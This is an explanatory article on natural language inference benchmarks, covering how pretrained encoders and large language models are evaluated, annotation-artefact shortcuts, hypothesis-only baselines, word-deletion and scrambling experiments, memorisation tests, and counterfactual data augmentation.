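# Pretrained language models and natural language inference: where they fail, and whether they meet logical and causal requirements

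## The inference task and how pretrained models are applied to it

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. Taking the premise as given, it labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, or neutral if the premise leaves it open. For several years researchers used NLI as a main test of whether a program understands language, because a correct judgement can depend on almost any part of a sentence's meaning, including word meaning, tense, negation and what a pronoun refers to.

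In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave annotators one photo caption with an example of each label. The caption, which serves as the premise, is "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the caption neither establishes it nor rules it out. Entailment is directional. Animals outdoors need not be dogs, so swapping the premise and hypothesis turns the entailment into a neutral pair.

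### A looser standard than logic

In logic, one sentence entails another if the first cannot be true without the second being true. For example, "Pat is a fluffy cat" entails "Pat is a cat". NLI uses a weaker standard, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

The two standards give different labels to a pair from Bowman and colleagues' data, with the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators chose entailment. But the males could be boys, as in a match between two primary schools, which would make the premise true and the hypothesis false. A logician would therefore have to label the pair neutral.

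Contradiction is also looser than it is in logic. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" can both be true, since they may be about different boats. They conflict only if they describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues saw problems with either assumption. If two sentences need not describe the same event, almost nothing contradicts anything except sweeping universal claims. If they always do, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts an unrelated sentence about lunch. They therefore had every hypothesis describe the same photographed scene as its premise, so a dog mentioned in both sentences is normally the same dog.

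The instructions also told annotators to use the caption and what they knew about the world. Background knowledge is therefore a legitimate part of the task, and a system that used strict logic alone would be marked wrong on some examples. The problem arises when a system uses background knowledge in place of the premise instead of using it to interpret the premise.

### The datasets

Bowman and colleagues' dataset is the Stanford NLI corpus, or SNLI. Its premises are captions of photos from Flickr, and about 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, one for each label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which was built the same way but takes its premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The training data and the "matched"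 test set cover only five of these. The "mismatched" test set covers the other five, which provides a mild check of how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

RTE merges data from several yearly competitions on textual entailment, with sentences from news and Wikipedia. WNLI recasts a pronoun puzzle as inference. Its hypothesis repeats part of the premise with a name or noun in place of an ambiguous pronoun, and the system must decide whether that reading is right. Both datasets combine neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailment". *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined MNLI, RTE and WNLI with six other language tasks in one benchmark with a public leaderboard, which became the usual test for new models.

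| Dataset | Training pairs | Labels | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,152 | 3 | 34.3% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 3 | 36.5% matched, 35.6% mismatched |
| RTE | about 2,500 | 2 | about 50% |
| WNLI | 634 | 2 | 65% on the test set |

The last column matters when comparing scores. An accuracy of 60% is far above guessing on MNLI, but on the WNLI test set it is worse than always answering "not entailment".

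### How a fine-tuned encoder reaches a label

Most of the early work on these datasets used encoders, for which BERT was the template. Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced it at Google in *BERT* (2018). BERT is trained in two stages, and the first, masked-word pretraining, needs no labels. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage at random, replaces most of them with a blank marker, and trains the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. To do this, the network computes a vector for each token, a list of 768 or 1,024 numbers depending on the model's size. These vectors, which vary with the surrounding words, are the pretrained representations.

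The other common method, next-word pretraining, trains a network to predict each word from the words to its left. OpenAI's GPT models and their many successors are trained this way. Devlin and colleagues argued that the left-to-right restriction hurts performance on sentence pairs, and the smaller version of BERT did beat the first GPT, a network of almost the same design, by 84.6% to 82.1% on MNLI. They also gave BERT a second pretraining task, predicting whether two passages are neighbours in a document, hoping it would teach the model how sentences relate. This task seems to have mattered little, since scores stayed level or rose slightly when Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped it in *RoBERTa*.

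The second stage, fine-tuning, uses labelled pairs. The software splits both sentences into tokens and joins them into one sequence: a start marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis, and another separator. Each token enters the network as the sum of three vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and the sentence it belongs to. Then 12 or 24 layers of self-attention recompute every vector as a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence. In the dogs example, the vector for "animals" can pick up information from "dogs" in the first layer, so the network processes the two sentences together instead of encoding each one separately and then comparing them.

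After the last layer, the vector at the start marker serves as a summary of the whole pair. Call it $h$. A small classifier turns it into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with one row per label and $b$ holds one number per label. Devlin and colleagues leave $b$ out, while later descriptions such as *Improving BERT with Syntax-aware Local Attention* (2020) include it. The product $Wh + b$ gives three scores $z_k$, and the softmax makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

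$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 0.5 and −1 for entailment, neutral and contradiction become probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, so the model predicts entailment. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a single pair is $-\log p$ of the correct label. The loss here is 0.24 if entailment is correct and 3.24 if contradiction is correct. In the second case, the next update raises the contradiction score and lowers the other two. The updates change $W$ and every weight in the network beneath it. Devlin and colleagues ran through the data three times, which took at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips.

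They note that the summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. A good MNLI score therefore depends on both pretraining and labelled examples. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how much the examples contribute. The larger BERT reached 61.8% on MNLI's matched set after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, 76.4% after 5,000, and 86.7% after the full training set. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the labels, so any feature that predicts the label in the training set will lower it. This includes shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label but don't make it correct.

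### How a large language model answers

T5, the model in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), was still trained on labelled pairs but had no classifier. Its input was plain text beginning with the task's name, and its output was a word, such as "contradiction". Large language models (LLMs) are usually applied without a classifier or task-specific training. The evaluator gives the model a prompt containing an instruction, the premise and the hypothesis, and checks which answer the model makes most probable.

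Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, for instance, end the prompt by asking for one word, "entailment, neutral, or contradiction". For the models they run themselves, they compare the log-probabilities of these words as the next word and choose the highest. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, do the same with the letters of a multiple-choice question. The predicted label is the $k$ that maximises $\log P(w_k \mid \text{prompt})$, where $w_k$ is the answer word or letter for label $k$.

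With this method, an answer word can be probable for reasons unrelated to the pair, and the model then gives one label far too often. Fine-tuned classifiers mostly avoid this problem. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's comparison, Muse Glimmer 30B scored only 67.2% on MNLI, against 88% to 90% for the other three open models, and they attribute its low raw accuracy to such a bias. They correct for this by subtracting each answer's average score over the whole dataset before picking the highest, which removes a constant preference without using the correct labels. Accuracy on the adjusted scores is called "centred accuracy".

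Examples in the prompt used to make a large difference. Madaan and colleagues tested six pretrained-only models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. With no examples, the models did poorly on four of five inference datasets. One worked example raised accuracy sharply, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Newer models rely less on examples. In the 2026 comparison, the pretrained-only version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reached 88.8% on MNLI with none.

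A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the direct method, the model produces the label in a single pass through its layers. A reasoning model first writes a chain of text, in which each new word becomes part of the input for the next, so the probability of its answer depends on both the prompt and the chain. In the chain it can restate the premise, test a possible counterexample and change course. Hosted reasoning models may not return answer probabilities, and centring is impossible without them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested one reasoning model, Grok 4.7, on 400 items per task. It had the best score of all, 77.9%, on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. On the supposedly easier MNLI it scored 71.8%, lower than every direct-answering system except Muse Glimmer. The margin of error with 400 items is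 about four points either way, so the gap to the best systems on MNLI is real, but one model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

### Why the test looked solved

MNLI scores rose quickly after 2017. All the figures below are for the test set.

| System | Year | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, a neural network from before BERT | 2017 | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| OpenAI GPT | 2018 | 82.1% | 81.4% |
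| BERT, large version | 2018 | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| RoBERTa, several models combined | 2019 | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 2019 | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Human estimate | 2019 | 92.0% | 92.8% |

By late 2019, the best system matched human performance. A year later, *DeBERTa* (2020) reported the first single model to beat the human average on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, scoring 89.9 against 89.8.

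Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance on MNLI by showing crowdworkers 20 examples of each task, then taking the majority vote of five workers on 500 test items. They called the estimate conservative, and it probably is. On the items where all five workers agreed, their answer was right 98.5% of the time on the matched set and 99.2% on the mismatched set, compared with 96.4% and 90.8% for BERT. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) calls human baselines on benchmarks of this kind unreliable. "Human level" on MNLI meant the performance of briefly trained workers who had to guess how other annotators would label the items, while the models had learned those annotators' habits from 393,000 examples.

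That also helps to explain why LLMs have not pulled far ahead of older encoders on MNLI. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa scores 90.55% and beats GPT-4o-mini in nearly every condition tested. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI errors made by Llama 3.1 405B and found some ambiguity in every one. Once a model is near 90%, much of any further gain on MNLI would come from agreeing with particular annotators. LLM developers have mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. Among the major LLM releases up to 2024, Madaan and colleagues found one only in the GPT-3 paper.

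Early results suggested that models had weaknesses the headline scores did not show. GLUE included a diagnostic set of 1,100 hand-made inference items that isolate single phenomena. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that their 2018 baselines handled strong cues from individual words but struggled with logical structure. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that later submissions to the GLUE leaderboard did better on double negation, but that items with "or" stayed so hard that it described them as adversarial.

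### Two requirements

A model can predict the right label for bad reasons, so benchmark accuracy alone does not show that it draws inferences. The model must also meet a logical requirement and a causal one.

The logical requirement is that a model's answer depend on the meaning and form of the two sentences and hold across subject matter. For example, "Every nurse on the ward speaks Dutch" entails "Every nurse on the ward who works nights speaks Dutch". A model that meets the requirement still predicts entailment when the nurses, the ward and Dutch are replaced with welders, a shipyard and Polish. It no longer predicts entailment when "every" is replaced with "some" in both sentences, because the only Dutch speaker may work days. Strictly, the requirement applies only to inferences that depend on form. The inference from "dogs" to "animals" depends on what the words mean, so a substitution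 has to preserve the relation between them, as "roses" and "flowers" do.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that current models must be matching patterns, because they score at human level on data like their training data but do worse on other data. The evidence for this is limited. The sharp drop comes from a 2019 study of BERT. In the newer study that Lappin cites, which used sentence pairs from computer science papers, a fine-tuned RoBERTa lost only about two points on an unfamiliar subfield. The LLMs that did badly in that study were Llama 2 and Mistral, which newer models have since surpassed. Whether Lappin's claim holds for current models is an open empirical question.

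The causal requirement has two senses, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is that a model should correctly judge claims about cause and effect in the sentences it is given. For example, if the premise is that towns with more ice-cream sales have more drownings, and the hypothesis is that banning ice cream would prevent drownings, the correct label is neutral, because hot weather could explain both the sales and the drownings.

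The other sense concerns the model itself and requires that its answer be caused by the features that ought to decide it. In an RTE item printed in the T5 paper, for example, the premise mentions that "some 3000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves as ethnic Italians", and the hypothesis is "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants". The correct label is "not entailment" because the 3,000 are only the inhabitants who declared themselves ethnic Italians. To find out whether a model's answer depends on whom the number counts, a researcher has to intervene by changing that feature and holding the rest as fixed as possible. The answer should flip if the hypothesis becomes "Slovenia has 3,000 ethnic Italian inhabitants", but not if the edit changes only something irrelevant, such as the spelling of the number.

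A model can satisfy either sense without the other. An encoder trained on photo captions might respond to the right features but be unable to handle causal claims because its training data contained none. An LLM might accept "Smoking causes lung cancer" whatever the premise, because its training text contains the claim thousands of times. When the premise happens to support the claim, the LLM's causal judgement is correct even though the premise did not affect it.

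## Cues in the hypothesis, and what survives when words are removed

The simplest way to check whether a model's answer depends on the premise is to remove the premise. On SNLI and MNLI, a classifier that reads only the hypothesis does far better than guessing. The hypotheses must therefore contain cues to their labels, which a model that receives both sentences can also learn.

### How annotators' habits leave cues

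Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, searched the hypotheses that crowdworkers wrote for SNLI and MNLI for words that occur mostly under one label. They traced these patterns, which they call annotation artefacts, to a few writing habits. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral, they added something plausible that the premise left open, often a purpose, a cause, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For contradiction, they wrote "nobody", "no" or "never", or said that the person in the photo was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Even "cat" signals contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

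SNLI's instructions may have started some of the workers' habits. The sample caption about two dogs came with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words that most strongly signal entailment. The sample neutral sentence ended with a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of nine tokens because added detail takes more words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise.

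Examples can contain these cues and still be labeled correctly. "Nobody is in the pool" does contradict a caption about a boy swimming. But if almost every hypothesis containing "nobody" is a contradiction, a model can answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears and usually be right.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured this with the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a label $l$:

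$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w, l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the three labels are equally common and that 300 hypotheses contain "nobody", of which 270 are contradictions, 20 neutral and 10 entailments. Then $p(l \mid w)$ for contradiction is 0.9, compared with 1/3 for an uninformative word, and the PMI is $\log(0.9/\tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.99$, where zero would mean no association. Now suppose that "zeppelin" occurs in only two hypotheses, both contradictions. It scores higher than "nobody" on both measures, with a probability of 1.0 and a PMI of 1.10, although two sentences are almost no evidence.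 Gururangan and colleagues reduced the effect of such rare words by adding 100 to every count. The counts for "nobody" become 370, 120 and 110, and its PMI falls to 0.62. The counts for "zeppelin" become 102, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.01.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) counts pairs of adjacent words in SNLI's training hypotheses and finds that some occur mostly or only with one label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, and 86% of the occurrences of "is sleeping" are in contradictions.

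### Classifiers that never see the premise

Individual cue words are fairly rare, so a classifier is needed to measure how well all the cues together predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on hypotheses and their labels. Poliak and colleagues used a pre-BERT neural network that processes the hypothesis in both directions, condenses it into one vector and classifies that vector. On SNLI, fastText reached 67.0% accuracy and the neural network 69.0%, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI's matched set, they reached 53.9% and 55.5%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

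Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets. On six, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label, and its lead was by far the largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for them. On the other four, it always guessed the most common label. One of those four, much like WNLI, recasts pronoun puzzles as inference. Each sentence appears once with the right noun in place of the pronoun and once with the wrong one. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 49.95% on this dataset, which is chance.

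Some hypotheses can be judged from knowledge about the world, so above-chance accuracy without the premise isn't always the result of an artefact. In one dataset, hypotheses state properties of the participants in an event, and a classifier given only the hypothesis scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system given both sentences (80.6%). Anyone can accept "Experts were sentient" and reject "The campaign was sentient" without a premise. In another dataset, the signal was an artefact of how the hypotheses were made. A program swapped words for supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps often left ungrammatical sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly marked as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly marked as entailed.

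To find out how much full models relied on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly, and "hard" items, which it does not. They then trained three strong models of the time on both sentences. The best, DIIN, got 93.4% of SNLI's easy items right but 72.7% of the hard ones, and on MNLI's matched set 87.6% against 64.1%. These gaps probably overstate the models' dependence on cues, because hard items are those whose wording points to the wrong label or to none, and such a set will also contain a disproportionate share of annotators' mistakes and debatable labels. Even so, 72.7% is more than twice the chance rate, so the models had learned something about the relation between the sentences.

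Newer systems also do worse on the hard items. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) used image models to turn SNLI premises into pictures and had GPT-4o label the hypotheses from the pictures. Both GPT-4o and a fine-tuned RoBERTa that read the text were considerably less accurate on hard items than on easy ones.

Deleting the easy items would not repair a dataset. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word only in neutral and entailed sentences, where it would become a cue for those labels instead. Deletion would also discard real inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing cues across the labels.

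### Removing and shuffling words

Hypothesis-only classifiers show that hypotheses contain cues to the label. Researchers have tested whether a model that reads both sentences needs more than these cues by damaging its input and measuring how much accuracy remains.

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, used a part-of-speech tagger to delete every word of one class from both the premise and the hypothesis. A BERT model fine-tuned on intact MNLI scored 83.7% on intact test items, 74.0% without verbs and 69.8% without nouns. When they instead removed the nouns from the training data and tested on intact sentences, BERT still scored 80.7%. Deleting adverbs lowered accuracy by 11 points, nearly as much as deleting nouns, even though there are fewer than a quarter as many adverbs. This is probably because the tagger counts "not" and "never" as adverbs.

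BERT correctly labelled some mutilated pairs that a human reader could not work out, such as one with the hypothesis "The that was in the was powdered." But given the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a", a person could also answer "contradiction", because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the nouns were. Removing nouns therefore leaves both cues that work without any premise and parts of the meaning that bear on the answer.

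A pretrained encoder may also partly restore the missing words, since masked-word pretraining trains it to do this. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, tested this on a dataset of paraphrases. RoBERTa correctly guessed a hidden noun 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. This could explain some of the accuracy that remains after words are removed, though RoBERTa could not recover most of the missing nouns.

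Word order also seemed to matter less than it should. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) used 100 scrambled versions of each test pair, with every word of both sentences moved out of its place. For 98.7% of MNLI pairs, a fine-tuned RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one scrambled version, compared with an accuracy of 90.6% on the intact pairs. The 98.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because picking labels at random would almost certainly give the correct one at least once in 100 tries.

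When RoBERTa labelled an intact pair correctly, it also gave the right label to 70.7% of the scrambled versions on average. A model that ignored word order would score 100% on this measure, and random guessing would score 33%. Word order therefore affected RoBERTa's answers in these cases, but the words alone were usually enough for it to give the right label.

Sinha and colleagues also gave two human experts 200 scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. The experts got 58% and 38% right. Selecting the pairs this way was bound to favour the model in the comparison, but the results show that people find the task difficult.

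Further training can make a model respond to scrambling. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to spread its probabilities evenly over the labels when a pair is scrambled. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would score if it gave every scrambled pair the same label. Accuracy on normal pairs rose slightly, from 90.5% to 90.8%. The model had learned to recognise scrambled text, which is different from learning to use word order in normal sentences. Its accuracy fell slightly on two of the three rounds of ANLI, the dataset of hypotheses written to fool models.

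### Large language models on damaged input

All of these results came from models that had learned MNLI's patterns from its training data. An LLM answering from a prompt has had no such training, so one might expect it to fail when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments in November 2026 with eight LLMs and several fine-tuned encoders, using up to 19 ways of damaging the input.

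To compare systems that start from different levels, they calculate retention, the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact input, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on damaged input and $c$ the chance rate, which is one divided by the number of labels. A value of 100 means no loss and 0 means a fall to chance. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa scores 87.8% on intact MNLI and 72.8% without nouns, so

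$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} = 100 \cdot \frac{39.5}{54.5} \approx 72$$

The same 15-point loss would leave a system that started at 50% with a retention of only 10. For most of the LLMs, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compute $R$ from centred accuracy, because damaged input pushes many of them towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items. Its retention is 22 on raw accuracy but 49 after centring, so about a third of the apparent loss came from a shift in its preferred answer.

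The table gives retention after all nouns are gone. The ANLI column averages the dataset's three rounds.

| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 43 | 38 |

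When words are removed, every system that answers directly retains 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, as a comparison of the two OLMo 3 models shows. Scrambling the words produced the same contrast, and the six LLMs that have centred scores retained 32–52% on MNLI and 2–26% on ANLI. Five worked examples with their nouns removed did not help a model adapt, but fine-tuning an encoder on such data does.

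Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model, is the exception, retaining nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI, and more on ANLI than any other system. This may be because a model that writes out its steps relies less on cues and works from whatever content is left. The evidence is limited, though, because Grok's figures come from raw accuracy on 400 items per task, and its MNLI retention is uncertain by roughly ten points either way.

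The two datasets also differ in the length of their premises, which are whole passages in ANLI. Deleting nouns from ANLI's first round removes about 24 words per premise, compared with about six on MNLI, so ANLI items lose more of their content. The contrast in the table is therefore suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of cues from that of longer, denser text.

### Memorised items or a weak benchmark

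LLMs may also do well on damaged MNLI items because they were trained on the original test items and still recognise them with words missing. The dataset has been on the web since 2017. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for such contamination in three ways.

They first hid one content word per item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. On tasks with sentence pairs, it succeeded up to 70% of the time, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occur nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, about the same for MNLI and ANLI.

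Another test measured how probable a model finds the rarest tokens in each item, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have seen before. OLMo 3 32B's scores were highest on ANLI's first two rounds, whose premises come from Wikipedia, which suggests familiarity with Wikipedia. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.

OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, so the researchers could also search it directly for exact runs of 13 words. They found matches for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, while long hypotheses from either dataset almost never appeared. If exposure produced robustness, results on ANLI should have been more robust than those on MNLI, but they are much more fragile.

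They then compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not. Of 80 such comparisons across the four open models, seven showed a statistically reliable difference, where chance alone would produce about four. Some of the seven favored the found items and some favored the others. On average, exposure made a difference of less than one point. However, the search covers an earlier version of OLMo's data, samples only two runs of words from each sentence, and misses paraphrased copies. No one outside the companies can run it for GPT-4o or the other hosted models.

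If cues in the hypothesis explain the robustness, models should lose less accuracy on easy items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, than on hard ones when words are removed. On MNLI this held for the three LLMs that kept the most accuracy without nouns. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, so words like "not" and "never" were gone, the three models instead lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. But the hosted models mostly showed no such pattern, and GPT-4o showed the opposite without nouns, so the MNLI results alone would not have settled whether cues explain the robustness.

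So they wrote a new test, with premises from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. They discarded any sentence that shared a 13-word run with OLMo's data. Two LLMs that were not in the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, the LLMs followed MNLI's original instructions and saw examples from its training set. For the cue-free style, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

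Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended label, and the researchers kept only pairs where the labels matched. This left 168 MNLI-style items, 148 cue-free items, and 52 pairs made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. A classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right but only 41.9% of the cue-free ones, so the two styles differ in cues.

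None of the models can have been trained on these items, so memorisation gives no reason to expect particular robustness on either style. If cues matter, the MNLI-style items should hold up better when nouns are removed and worse when function words are removed. The results, shown in the table as percent retention, match this prediction.

| System | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
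|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

All eight models, including the hosted ones and Grok, follow the pattern when nouns are removed, although DeepSeek's gap is only four points. All seven models given the other test show the reversal. Within the MNLI-style set, removing nouns lowered scores on easy items by 11 to 28 points less than on hard ones, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models.

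Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models stay accurate on corrupted items far more because of shortcuts in the benchmark than because of memorisation, and that this result is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. They do not take it as proof that the models lack understanding. All eight LLMs scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can draw the inference when the usual cues are missing. They argue that understanding the two sentences is enough for a high score on MNLI but isn't necessary, so the score does not show whether a model understood them.

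There is strong evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, since a model cannot remember an item written after its training. There is also good evidence that models use cues, but cues don't explain all of their performance. Without nouns, the models still kept 37–57% of their above-chance performance on the cue-free items, so something other than the known cues also remains when the nouns are removed. This could include overlap between the two sentences or a correct inference from the remaining words.

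The reversal also has more than one possible cause. Of the MNLI-style contradictions, 39% contain a negation word. Deleting "not" removes a cue but also changes the sentence's meaning, so even a model that understood negation perfectly would lose accuracy.

The fresh items have weaknesses too. Most received a label from a single volunteer, no volunteer was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. Keeping only the items on which the volunteer agreed with the intended label favours clear cases, which helps explain the very high scores on intact input. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than cues. Only one of the eight LLMs reasons before answering, although such models are now common.

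On other benchmarks, models can be robust to missing text for other reasons. Five of the LLMs kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research when all the evidence was removed, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

### Editing the data so that cues stop working

If cues mislead because they occur mostly under one label, one remedy is to make them occur under several. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, based their version of this remedy on a causal definition, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. They therefore asked people to change only what the label depends on.

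They started with 2,500 SNLI pairs. Some crowdworkers edited only the hypothesis, writing one version to fit each of the other two labels, and others edited only the premise in the same way. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", for example, one worker turned the entailed sentence "Students are indoors" into the contradiction "Students are on the soccer field". Three further workers checked each new pair, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. This left 6,664 edited pairs for training, 800 for tuning and 1,600 for testing.

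A BERT model fine-tuned on the original pairs lost more than 30 points of accuracy on pairs with edited premises. Fine-tuning on both the original and edited pairs raised its accuracy on the edited test pairs from 49.6% to 67.1%. The edits also removed most of the signal in the hypotheses. A classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 69% after training on the original data but did little better than guessing after training on both sets.

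Those gains were measured on test pairs that workers had edited in the same way as the training pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared models trained on the edited data with models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data. The edited data did not help the models generalise better, and sometimes made them less robust on challenge examples. Part of the reason may be that Kaushik and colleagues' workers often made the same few kinds of change, such as substituting one thing for another, altering a number, or adding or deleting a negation, so a model could learn to handle those edits and little else.

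LLMs have since made such editing much cheaper. In *DISCO* (2022), adding LLM-written counterfactuals to part of SNLI raised average accuracy on a group of robustness tests from 71.0% to 77.5%. Adding them to WANLI, another inference dataset, raised the average from 65.9% to 75.1%. The gains on datasets unlike the training data were smaller, at 2.7 and 2.1 points.

Román Jaimes targeted specific cues by finding the word pairs most strongly associated with each label in SNLI and sampling hypotheses that contain them. GPT-5-mini then rewrites each premise so that the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same, and two LLM judges must both approve the rewrite. Because every chosen hypothesis now appears with two different labels, the share of examples containing "nobody is" that are labelled contradiction falls from 100% to 50%.

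The model was ELECTRA-Small, an encoder already fine-tuned on SNLI. The main measure was consistency, the share of items for which the model labels both the original pair and its rewritten version correctly. A hypothesis-only classifier scores zero because it gives both pairs the same label, and their correct labels differ. Further training on the 14,631 rewritten pairs and their originals raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When Román Jaimes mixed in an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, resampled for each pass through the data, consistency again reached 81.0% and ordinary SNLI accuracy fell only to 88.4%.

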